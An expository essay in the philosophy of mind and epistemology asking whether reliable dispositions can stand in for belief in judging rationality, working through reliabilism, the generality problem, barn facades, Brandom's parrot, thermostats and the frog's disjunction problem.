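# Rationality without belief: can reliable dispositions do the work of beliefs?

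## What the question asks

Rationality without belief is the idea that a system can earn the approval people give to rational agents through its reliable responses to what happens to it, whether or not it believes anything. People ordinarily judge someone's rationality by what they believe and how they came to believe it. They call a juror rational because she thinks the defendant guilty on good evidence, and an investor irrational because he expects a share to rise because of a dream. The subject lies where epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) meets the philosophy of mind and the study of animal behaviour. Mark Kaplan's 1978 doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan is also titled *Rationality Without Belief*.

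### Belief, content and two uses of "rational"

In the philosopher's sense, to believe something is just to take it to be true. A woman can believe that the shop shuts at six without thinking about it. The object of her belief is a proposition, which is what an English sentence and its French translation have in common. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compared the way a belief relates a person to a proposition with the way a temperature relates an object to a number. Beliefs also come in strengths, which philosophers call credences and write as probabilities. The term "doxastic state" covers beliefs, credences and suspended judgment.

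A state's content is what it represents about its subject, and this determines when the state is accurate. Beliefs have content. Maps and road signs also have content without having beliefs, though their content comes from the people who make and read them.

Beliefs and actions can both be rational, but by different standards. The entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the formal standards for reasoning to logic and probability theory, and those for decisions to rational choice theory. A driver who believes a bridge has collapsed because he dreamt it, and so takes a longer route, acts sensibly on a belief he has no good reason to hold. A smoker who knows the medical evidence and badly wants to live, but smokes anyway, acts irrationally even though his beliefs are rational.

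Belief figures in the standard for action too. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal that, as an approximation, people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. *Rationality and Belief* (1984), a Pittsburgh dissertation, counts a choice as rational insofar as one may expect it to advance the chooser's goals. "Think" and "expect" both refer to belief. An account of rational action without belief has to replace them, and the most natural replacement is a requirement that choices of this sort usually do advance the chooser's goals. A gambler who misreads the odds every week, but whose misreadings happen to lead him to the winning horse, would meet this requirement without meeting the original standard.

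### Process reliabilism

The best-known attempt to judge beliefs by causal tendencies is process reliabilism. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, started from bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, and noticed that they all produce error a large part of the time. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, and that reliability is (as a first approximation) the tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* calls such a process truth-conducive. A ratio makes the idea more exact:

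reliability = true beliefs formed ÷ all beliefs formed

If a hiker's eyesight gives her 100 beliefs about distant animals and 80 are true, the process is 80 percent reliable. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, states the ratio as true beliefs to false ones, which for this hiker is 80 to 20.

Goldman didn't say how high the figure must be, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold below 1.0 and presumably well above 0.5, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. In Goldman's example, a man who got a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpsed it from far away, because beliefs from distant glimpses are wrong more often.

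Goldman's view would appeal to someone who hopes to do without belief, because it does not require the believer to be able to give any reasons. A person who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence can still have a justified belief, even if she could not defend it. Goldman also left open whether "tendency" means the frequency of truth in actual use or a propensity, which also covers uses that never happen. On the propensity reading, reliability is a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

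But the theory still takes belief as given. Goldman wanted to explain justification without using other terms of epistemic appraisal, such as "evident" or "has good grounds", so he gave examples of the terms he would allow himself, including "believes that", "is true" and "causes".

In the simple version of Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who tries to take belief out of the theory has to assess some other kind of output, perhaps a reading or a movement. "True" has to become "successful", since a movement is neither true nor false. "Justified" must also be dropped or replaced with something looser, because in Goldman's theory justification belongs to beliefs.

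The inputs must also be described without mentioning beliefs. Good reasoning from false premises cannot be expected to reach the truth, so Goldman requires reasoning and memory to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of their output beliefs are true when their input beliefs are true. A system that works in several stages will need the same allowance, so there must be conditions under which its intermediate states count as accurate. If those states also determine what the system does next, they already look a good deal like beliefs.

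### Four slots

Beddor explains reliability with a vending machine. A reliable one usually delivers the item the buyer selected, and nobody supposes that it believes anything, so we can judge something reliable without attributing beliefs to it. But we do need a success condition, a rule for which outputs count as right. A belief gets its success condition from its content. For example, the belief that it is raining succeeds as a belief if it is raining. The machine gets its condition from the buyer's choice. For an animal, or a program that nobody has given a goal, we still have to explain where the condition comes from, and much of the philosophical difficulty starts with that question.

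Very different systems can be compared on four features: their triggering conditions, their output, their success condition and their range of circumstances, which is the set of situations, with their frequencies, over which one measures reliability. The first two come from the idea of a disposition. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, writes a disposition as a conditional: if condition C holds, object O will enter, or is likely to enter, state S. For example, salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve (the manifestation) when someone puts it in water (the trigger).

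| System | Triggering conditions | Output | Success condition | Range of circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Contact with water | It dissolves | None | Water not yet saturated |
| Vending machine | Payment and a pressed button | An item drops | The item is the one selected | Ordinary use, including days when stock is low |
| Eyesight | Light from an object reaches the eye | A belief about the object | The belief is true | Ordinary viewing, near and far, in clear air and haze |

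The salt is included because its cell is empty. It dissolves with great regularity, but a grain that failed to dissolve would not have made a mistake, because regularity alone doesn't give a system anything to be right or wrong about.

Whether a system counts as reliable can depend on the range of circumstances considered, even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose a vending machine delivers the right item 98 times in 100 when full and 50 times in 100 when nearly empty. In an office where it is full nine-tenths of the time and nearly empty the rest, its reliability is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 93 percent. In an office where it is full half the time and nearly empty the other half, its reliability is 74 percent. Beddor points out that eyesight would likewise be unreliable in a world full of mirages. He mentions two ways to set the range, by situations close to the believer's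 own or by conditions normal for the process. The second is ambiguous, since "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen.

The triggering conditions also raise what epistemologists call the generality problem. One can describe the same process as vision, as vision of a dog, or as vision of a dog on a Tuesday afternoon, and each description may yield a different ratio. Goldman saw that if a description is narrow enough to fit only one event, the process is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. He thought that people describe processes broadly in practice, but he had no exact rule for how broadly. Dropping belief does not remove the problem, because a button press can be described in as many ways as a glance.

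### What a belief might be

Functionalists also connect belief with dispositions, but they start by asking what a mental state is. They answer that it is whatever has certain typical causes and effects. Lewis's *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) illustrates this with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that typically results from setting the combination and typically makes the lock open when someone pulls gently. The alignment of slots in a row of discs inside the lock has exactly those causes and effects, so that alignment is the state of being unlocked. Lewis argued that pains and other experiences are likewise the physical states that fill their causal roles. In 1968, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong gave a similar definition that emphasised effects, describing a mental state as primarily a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort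 of behaviour".

The word "typical" lets the theory handle exceptions. A man with total paralysis can be in pain and never show it, since his state is still of the kind that usually makes people wince. But a state is typical only relative to some population. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper on Lewis, argues that if "typical" means statistically normal in a population, then Lewis's recipe leaves entirely open what any given individual believes or feels. The draft does not treat this as a reason to give up functionalism.

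Belief fits Armstrong's formula badly. Godfrey-Smith observes that two people who believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may do almost anything, depending on what they want and what else they believe. Even in a quiz with a million dollars at stake, the one who suspects a trick will answer differently, so no behaviour is typical of that belief. Godfrey-Smith thinks the closest one can get to the formula is to treat a belief as a function that takes in the rest of a person's psychology and gives out dispositions to behave.

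Lewis's 1972 paper avoids this problem by defining all the mental states together, so the definition doesn't depend on any behaviour peculiar to a single belief. Lewis imagines a detective telling people in a drawing room how X, Y and Z murdered the host. The listeners have never heard these names, but they learn what the names mean from the parts X, Y and Z play in the story. Everyday psychology is the same kind of story. It consists of platitudes about what causes beliefs, desires and pains and what these lead to, and "belief" names whatever plays belief's part in it.

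Schwitzgebel's account is looser and closer to ordinary life. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so when asked, to look there when she wants a beer, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions concern behaviour, conscious experience and further thinking. She has the belief if she matches the cluster closely enough, and the context determines how close is enough. No single disposition is necessary. A man too stingy to offer his guest a beer may still believe it is there. Some people are in between believing and not believing. Geraldine sincerely denies to a friend that her teenage son smokes marijuana, yet she sees through his denials when he comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really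 believes.

These accounts do not eliminate belief. Explaining a lock's unlocked state by the position of its slotted discs does not show that locks are never unlocked. Lewis said explicitly that his definitions make mental terms dispensable in principle without making the states unreal; if the theory is true, the states it describes exist. Schwitzgebel's account is a reduction only in a loose sense. He says what having a belief amounts to, but his cluster of dispositions includes some that involve other beliefs. He also disclaims any plan to reduce belief to something else and grants that talk of belief has no substitute.

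### Three projects

An appeal to dispositions can serve at least three projects. Reduction explains belief in terms of dispositions or causal roles, so anything that has the right ones has beliefs. Reliabilism assesses the tendencies of a process and still treats beliefs as what the process produces. Replacement assesses the dispositions without any appeal to belief, so its verdict would stand even if the system had no beliefs. Only replacement gives rationality without belief in the full sense.

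It is easy to mistake renaming beliefs for doing without them. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker attributes beliefs to language models, and the audience objects that models are just patterns of activation. The speaker offers "subjective distributions" instead, and the audience objects to "subjective". Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, suggests "belief*" for a machine's version of belief, without any commitment to consciousness, and expects that people will forget to pronounce the asterisk. If a substitute term still stands for a state that represents the world as being some way and guides action accordingly, only the name seems to have changed.

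Animals and machines both give us reasons to want an account of rationality that doesn't require belief. Behavioural ecologists often interpret an animal's behaviour as a rational adaptation to its surroundings, and they can measure how much food a bird gains by its choices without first deciding whether it has beliefs about seeds. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) examines whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by considering their internal representations and their dispositions to act. That is a large inquiry, and someone who needs to know how far to trust a model's answers may not want to wait for the result.

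Another possibility is that everyday psychology is wrong. If no three people come close to fitting the detective's story, then "X", "Y" and "Z" name nobody. Lewis accepted that, likewise, if the platitudes about the mind are badly false, "belief" names nothing. Paul Churchland argued that they are badly false. If he is right, a standard of rationality that depends on belief applies to nothing, but one based only on reliable responses could still be used. Donald Davidson held, by contrast, that a creature without beliefs cannot be rational.

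## Reliable response in a thermometer and a parrot

People infer much of what they know from something else, as when a man sees wet umbrellas in the hall and concludes that it is raining. Philosophers call knowledge non-inferential when the person has not inferred it, as when he looks through the window and sees the rain. David Armstrong wanted to explain what makes such a belief knowledge if the believer has no reasons to offer for it. In his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, he compared the belief to a thermometer reading.

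If a thermometer shows 20 °C in a room at 15 °C, its reading resembles a false belief. If the room happens to be at 20 °C but the needle is stuck there, the reading resembles a lucky guess. In a good thermometer, the laws of nature tie the reading to the temperature, so that, given how it works and the condition it is in, it would not show 20 °C unless the room were at 20 °C. Armstrong held that non-inferential knowledge is belief tied to the facts in the same way. In *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (2009 online edition), he argues that a law-like connection between the belief and the thing believed is at least a necessary condition for such knowledge.

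On Armstrong's account, when a reliable thermometer gives a reading, the temperature matches it. Beddor describes a comparison by Richard Feldman that also includes the opposite direction. When it is 98 degrees outside, a perfectly reliable thermometer reads 98, and if it were not 98 degrees, it would not. An instrument that stays blank except at exactly 0 °C meets only Armstrong's condition, because it is never wrong but fails to register nearly every temperature. We might say that a thermometer good in both directions "knows" the temperature, though Beddor calls this knowledge metaphorical.

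On Armstrong's model, thermometers don't have knowledge either. The model compares a thermometer's reading with a belief to explain what turns a belief into knowledge, so it presupposes belief, just as process reliabilism does. Someone who hopes to do without belief would have to use the model differently, and ask whether the thermometer already has whatever we approve of in the knower.

### What the parrot lacks

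Robert Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, thinks reliable response is not enough for belief, although he first grants reliabilists a good deal. He imagines a specialist in Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones at a glance. She can't point to any feature that distinguishes them, and she doesn't trust these impressions, so she examines each fragment under a microscope and runs chemical tests before she publishes anything. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her first impressions are usually right. When the tests confirm one, they can reasonably say that she knew all along. So a reliable disposition can turn a true belief into knowledge even when the believer has no reasons for it.

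Brandom argues against letting reliability replace reasons everywhere, as if having reasons mattered only because people who believe things for reasons tend to be right. He starts from how unusual the pottery expert is. If she trusted herself, she would have a reason for her belief: she is inclined to call the fragment Toltec and is usually right about such things, so it is probably Toltec. Most reliable perceivers have a reason of this kind. Professional chicken-sexers, as Brandom heard the story, sort chicks by smell while believing that they do it by sight, but they normally learn that they are good at it. Knowledge from reliability alone requires someone who is reliable, doesn't think so, and believes anyway. Brandom accepts that such people can exist and that some of their beliefs are knowledge, though he calls those beliefs cognitively irresponsible.

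He then asks whether everyone could always be like this. In a community whose members never had reasons for their beliefs, nobody could take anybody else to be reliable, because taking someone to be reliable already supplies a reason. For example, if she says it is raining and I take her to be usually right, I have a reason to bring an umbrella. The members would indicate things to one another as instruments do, but they would not rely on the indications, since they would draw no conclusions from them.

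This step seems open to doubt. A greenhouse controller might have three temperature sensors, act on the middle reading, and disconnect any sensor that keeps straying from the other two. It would respond differently to reliable and unreliable indicators, yet it would have no reasons. Brandom could answer that the controller merely has one more reliable response, to disagreement among sensors, and that this falls short of judging a sensor untrustworthy. That answer depends on what judging is, which is the subject of his main argument.

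Brandom points out that the world is full of reliable indicators. Iron rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones. Land mines explode under anything above a certain weight. Both sort the things that act on them into kinds, but nobody thinks iron applies the concept of wetness. A trained parrot that says "That's red" in front of red things makes the same noise, on the same occasions, as a person reporting what she sees. So the difference between the parrot and the person can't be how reliably the noise follows the colour.

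Brandom locates the difference between a person's report and a parrot's in inference. Someone who reports that a thing is red commits herself to the claim that it is coloured and rules out the claim that it is green. If challenged, she can defend her report by saying that the thing is scarlet. Her report can also serve as a premise or a conclusion, which the parrot's cannot. Brandom holds that a response without such inferential connections does not apply a concept. The response is not a belief either, because a belief has content that one could state in a sentence, and having such content requires concepts. He presents these connections as a minimum requirement and says he knows of no plausible alternative way to draw the line.

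Brandom adds that a reliabilist who refuses to draw any line here is no longer talking about knowledge. That would be a serious objection to someone trying to explain knowledge, but it is less serious for defenders of the replacement project, who change the subject on purpose. They can agree that the parrot believes nothing and still ask how well it responds. But they need a success condition, and iron, like salt, has none. A parrot that says "red" when shown a lime makes a mistake only by the rules of English and the aims of its trainer.

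### Putting a response to use

Reliabilists can reply, without appealing to reasons, that the parrot has no belief because its "red" doesn't guide what it does next. The philosopher Fred Dretske held, roughly, that an internal indicator becomes a belief when learning gives it control of some movement because of what it indicates. In a footnote, Brandom names Dretske's programme as one of several that he finds weakest at distinguishing beliefs from other indicating states.

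Guiding something is too weak a condition by itself, since even the pressure plate in a land mine meets it by controlling the detonator. Dretske's learning requirement excludes the mine, but it seems to admit a parrot that has learned to peck a red key for a nut, and the peck isn't obviously more thoughtful than the squawk.

Suppose the bird also eats red berries and leaves green ones when it is hungry, but ignores both when it is full. After a few shocks from red floor tiles, it walks around red tiles but still eats red berries. The effect of its response to red now depends on its hunger and its history. Godfrey-Smith observed that the belief that Baltimore is in Maryland likewise has no fixed effect. This bird is a much better candidate for belief than the one with the key. But a state whose effects depend on what it combines with works much like a premise, so the reply is now close to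 Brandom's own view.

Brandom and the reliabilist would still disagree about when a transition between states counts as an inference. We could teach the original parrot to say "coloured" whenever it has said "red". Brandom would presumably see only a second habit, because he explains inference through commitments that a speaker takes on and that others may ask her to justify. A reliabilist could say that enough transitions of the right sort are all that inference requires. If Brandom is right, it is hard to see how a creature that cannot give and ask for reasons could have beliefs, however flexible its behaviour. If the reliabilist is right, the berry-eating bird does have beliefs, or something near them. The reliabilist's reply therefore does more to support reducing belief to dispositions than replacing belief with them. The plain thermometer is the better test of replacement, since nobody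 is tempted to say that it believes anything.

### One event, many processes

The thermometer raises the generality problem again, which is the difficulty of saying which process produced an output. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the best-known version. Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple near the house. The sequence of events, from light reaching her eyes through nerves firing to the belief, happens only once. Reliability is a tendency, which only something repeatable can have, so the reliabilist has to assess a type of process to which the sequence belongs.

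The process that produced Smith's belief belongs to endlessly many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is judging from a maple-like leaf shape that a maple is near, which is very reliable. A third is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally very unreliable, although here the obstruction is a window pane. Until someone specifies which type counts, the theory implies nothing about Smith's case.

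Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to give believable verdicts, and to stay true to the idea that reliability makes beliefs justified. Picking types case by case to suit our intuitions is like explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins. A proposal with just two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, might well give sensible verdicts, but they would depend on what counts as "adequate", not on reliability. A thermometer maker could cheat in the same way by counting only readings taken "when the instrument is suited to the conditions".

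Everyday categories don't settle the matter either. Smith can learn from a brief and hasty scan that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories are also too numerous, since one visual process can be an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a case of face recognition. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

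They separate this from the choice of a range of circumstances, which remains to be made once we have settled on a type. A simple instrument lets us see that choice by itself. Imagine a thermometer that is always right between −10 and 50 °C and shows an arbitrary number outside those limits. Ignoring the odd fluke, its reliability is just the share of its readings taken within the limits:

reliability = readings taken between −10 and 50 °C ÷ all readings taken

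The thermometer's readings are all correct in a kitchen and all wrong in an industrial freezer kept at −18 °C. At a hut in the far north, 60 percent are correct, because 400 of the year's 1,000 readings fall on days colder than −10 °C.

A correct reading of 5 °C at the hut on a night in May can also be grouped with other readings in several ways. The figures are invented.

| The reading considered as | Readings in the group | Correct readings | Reliability |
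|---|---|---|---|
| One taken at the hut this year | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| One taken at the hut in May | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| One taken at the hut on a May night | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| One taken at the hut between −10 and 50 °C | 600 | 600 | 100% |

A person in the hut may not be able to use the last row, although it looks like the one to choose, because the thermometer doesn't show whether the true temperature is within the limits. If it correctly showed 5 °C on 30 occasions in the year and also showed 5 °C by chance on 10 bitterly cold days, a reading of 5 °C would be right 30 times in 40, and Armstrong's connection between reading and temperature would hold only 75 percent of the time. The same reading in the kitchen is right every time.

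### Barn facades

The best-known example of this dependence on surroundings is in Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the country with his son and naming what they pass. "That's a barn," he says, and it is one. He has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and most people would say that he knows it is a barn. But the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and hasn't met any, but if one had stood in that spot, he would have taken it for a barn. Once people learn this, they are inclined to say that he doesn't know.

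The false barns had no effect on Henry, and the light reached his eyes from a real barn in the usual way. Goldman concluded that a good causal chain isn't enough for knowledge. To know something, a person must be able to tell the actual situation apart from any relevant situation in which it is false. He left open which situations are relevant, including whether it would matter if the only false barns were in Sweden, or if there had once been a single one there and it was gone. He considered the view that Henry's circumstances settle this and the view that it also depends on what the speaker has in mind. He was attracted to the second view but stayed officially neutral.

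Brandom places Barn Facade County, which has one real barn and 999 facades, inside larger territories. The other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, the other states are as full of facades as the county, and the world as a whole has more real barns than facades. He gives numbers only for the county, so we can assume that every county has 1,000 buildings that look like barns, each of the country's 50 states has 100 counties, and there are 95 million real barns and no facades abroad.

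| Territory | Real barns | Facades | How often "That's a barn" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spot where he is looking | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| The county | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| The state | 99,001 | 999 | 99% |
| The country | 103,901 | 4,896,099 | 2% |
| The world | 95,103,901 | 4,896,099 | 95% |

All five descriptions of the man's location are true. Brandom argues that nothing in nature makes any one of them the correct range, so the natural facts don't settle whether the man is reliable. This counts against Goldman's aim of doing without other terms of epistemic appraisal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks among reliabilism's main attractions.

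On his account, to call someone reliable is to endorse an inference from what she reports to what is so. The inference from "she reports a barn" and "she is in the county" to "there is a barn" is bad, but it becomes good if the second premise is "she is in the state". These are different inferences, so the verdicts don't conflict. Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) describes a similar attitude, treating someone as a thermometer, which means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts.

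Each figure in the table is as objective as any frequency, once we have fixed the territory and the numbers in it. If a buyer wants a thermometer for her kitchen, how reliable it would be there is a matter of fact. But dispositions alone don't settle whether a system is reliable until we specify a range, so anyone who calls a system rational on the strength of its dispositions has to defend a choice of range. On Brandom's account, the reasons for that choice belong to the assessor. The thermometer still needs no reasons or beliefs. The example is also extreme, as Brandom admits, because verdicts rarely flip back and forth as the territory grows. For a thermometer that never leaves the kitchen, every sensible range gives much the same score.

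Recent replies to the generality problem mostly concern the type of process. Martin Jönsson, whose experiments Beddor reports, showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, one group rated how reliable the character's process was and another rated how justified the belief was, and the ratings were strongly correlated. This is decent evidence that people share a way of sorting processes, but not that they sort them correctly. A shared habit among assessors is also roughly what we would expect on Goldman's second view.

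Jack Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, looks to cognitive science instead. He identifies a process by the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, together with the values of all the psychological variables that affect how it runs. Beddor explains that for Smith these would include the lighting, the size of the image on her retina and how she divides her attention, but not the day of the week. I find no comparably principled rule in everyday talk, and Lyons's reply seems the most promising of the replies.

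Lyons's scheme also doesn't resolve the case of Barn Facade County. Henry's procedure and attention are the same in every county, so the scheme assigns him one type of process throughout, and we still have to choose the territory over which to measure its reliability.

Another proposal fits the thermometer better. Wunderlich (2003), in *Vector reliability*, draws on work in ethics about comparing outcomes without adding everyone's welfare into a single total. A thermometer could likewise have a separate score for each temperature band. One that is accurate from −10 to 60 °C is better than one that is accurate from −10 to 50 °C. One that is accurate from −40 to 30 °C is neither better nor worse than the first until we know where it will be used. By contrast, *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) sorts processes by how a person forms her degree of confidence in what she believes.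 That may work for Smith, but it doesn't help with a system that has no beliefs. Beddor thinks it is still in dispute whether the replies he surveys succeed.

### How many mechanisms?

A thermostat adds a switch to the thermometer, so the temperature reading guides what the device does. People can even explain its behavior as they explain one another's actions, by saying that it closes the switch because it "wants" the room warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers this explanation instructive but false.

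Bennett's reason is that a single mechanism already explains everything the thermostat does. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 °F and opens when it rises to 70 °F. This describes the same behaviour as saying that the thermostat tries to keep the room near 68 °F, but mentions no goal. Bennett allows talk of thoughts and wants only where it unifies behaviours that no single mechanism covers. An animal after food may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to various sights, smells and sounds. In all these episodes, the animal has evidence that some movement will get it food, and makes that movement. Someone who sees this pattern can predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow, which would be very hard to predict from its chemistry.

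Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its claim to thoughts when scientists discovered a single mechanism in it. Bennett answered that it matters whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would then have no thoughts about catching them. Bennett accepts this conclusion for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. But a creature that makes the same movement in response to many different sensory clues passes his test.

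Bennett says the line between systems that have thoughts and those that don't is a matter of degree. We shouldn't attribute thoughts to a system if a single mechanism is behind its behavior, but we can if there are thousands. For cases in between, attributing thoughts is "permissible but not very good". Brandom's line looks more like a difference in kind, since a response either can serve as a premise or cannot. But inferential networks vary in size, and he doesn't say how many connections "red" must have before a speaker has the concept.

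The number of mechanisms in a system depends on how we describe it, a difficulty that resembles the generality problem. The greenhouse controller could open vents, run fans and draw blinds in response to heat, humidity and sunlight. It has one mechanism if we describe it as a single program, but dozens if we describe it circuit by circuit. Bennett limits this choice by asking whether the inputs form one sensory kind for the creature itself and the outputs one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable quantities, but how few is again a matter of judgment. So the evidence favours a difference of degree between the thermostat and the hunting animal, even if the difference is large.

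Reliability doesn't rise along the same scale. A cheap thermostat may hold its temperature more reliably than a fox catches rabbits, but it cannot allow for misleading input. If someone holds a match near its sensor, it shuts off the heating even in a freezing room. The controller with three sensors would disconnect the heated one and keep using the other two. This ability is a small part of what people praise in a rational person, who discounts a witness when other witnesses contradict him. We can test for it without deciding whether the controller believes anything.

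Bennett's borderline case is a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. People naturally say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks that flicking out its tongue is the way to get it. If one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett expects that thoughtful people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop attributing that thought to the chameleon. They would probably still say that it had missed when its tongue came back empty.

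## Error and content in a frog's snap

People assume they know what a chameleon is after, so they can say its tongue missed when it comes back empty. It is harder to say what a frog is after, because frogs snap at flies but also at dark pellets that someone moves past them. The tongue may hit the pellet squarely. If the snap was still a mistake, the mistake must lie in the signal from the eye that triggered it, and a signal can be mistaken only if it has content.

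### What sets off a snap

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) report in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. To find out what the eye responds to, they recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve and of the fibres' endings in the brain. The frog faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere, where the experimenters moved small objects around using a magnet on the outside.

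"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" describes four main kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve. One kind responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth, called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. A fibre of this kind stayed silent when a dark square slightly wider than the area it covers moved in edge first, but fired when a corner came first. It didn't respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The experimenters were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

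That name was too specific, because later researchers found no type of fibre leaving the eye of a frog or toad that responds only to prey. Toads distinguish prey from other things deeper in the brain, where cells combine signals from several kinds of fibre. When experimenters moved strips of cardboard past toads, the toads tried to catch a strip travelling lengthwise, like a worm, more often as it got longer, up to a limit. Making a strip longer across its direction of travel had the opposite effect. *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (2010 online edition) adds that experience can partly modify how toads recognise prey. But in *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination*, frogs that earned food by choosing moving dummies of the right colour still mostly chose the darkest one after 120 trials.

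Shape, darkness and movement are cues to food, but none of them is the same as being food, and a lead pellet can have all three.

### When the signal means whatever causes it

Philosophers usually simplify the frog's disposition. A small, dark, moving object triggers a signal in the brain, and the signal triggers a snap. This gives us the triggering conditions and the output, and we can take a pond as the range of circumstances, but we still lack a success condition. The most direct way to get one from causes is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the crude causal theory:

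a signal of type R represents things of type C if and only if Cs cause Rs

If a signal represents whatever causes it, the frog's signal represents both flies and pellets, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat has made no mistake either. Every apparent error would count as correct, because its cause would be part of what the signal represents.

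The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem because the frog's signal ends up meaning "fly or pellet". The problem also arises without error. If Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, Scott hasn't made a mistake, but on the crude theory his thought is partly about talk of dogs.

Knowing what causes the signal most often doesn't help much in deciding what it means. If the signal meant its most frequent cause, snapping at a stray pellet would be an error in a pond full of flies, but snapping at a fly would be an error in a tank where experimenters mostly use pellets. We could instead say that the signal means whatever causes it under good conditions, but then we have to say which conditions are good without describing them as the ones in which the frog gets it right.

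The choice of content also changes the frog's reliability. In this invented example, the same frog snaps 100 times in each of three places.

| Place | Snaps at flies | Snaps at pellets | Score if the target is a small dark moving thing | Score if the target is a fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed tank | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Pellet tank | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

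The thermometer's reliability depended on where we measured it. The frog's score in the mixed tank is either 100 or 50 percent, depending on which target we assume, even after we have fixed the place and recorded every snap. Watching the frog for longer wouldn't decide between the two figures, because both are consistent with everything it does. In the pond, where we may suppose its ancestors lived, the two targets always coincide.

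### Indication and dependence

Dretske tried to make room for error by combining a very strict kind of reliability with a function. On his definition, the frog's signal indicates a fly only if, given normal background conditions,

P(fly | signal) = 1

A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it rings only when someone presses it. If squirrels start pressing the buttons, the bell no longer indicates visitors. So indication is never false, and Dretske needs something else to explain error. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's account of the theory, the learning that puts an indicator in control of a movement also gives it the function of continuing to indicate the same thing. It then represents that thing, and can do so falsely. If the frog's signal gained control of the tongue in a pond where only flies set it off, it would misrepresent a pellet in the tank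 as a fly.

But in that pond the signal also indicated small dark moving things. Dretske noticed the same ambiguity in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the function of the bacteria's magnets is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have performed it perfectly, even though the result looks like an error.

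Dretske suggested that the ambiguity disappears in creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because their internal state then couldn't represent any fixed list of cues. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so there is a complete list. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour. That leaves the ambiguity in place for inborn responses.

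Requiring a probability of 1 causes another problem. If one in every 100 specks that set off the signal in the ancestral pond was a drifting seed, the probability of a fly was 0.99, so the signal never indicated flies, however much it helped the frogs feed. Dretske could try to exclude ponds with seeds from the background conditions, but it is hard to do this without choosing the conditions to fit the answer. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, although he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

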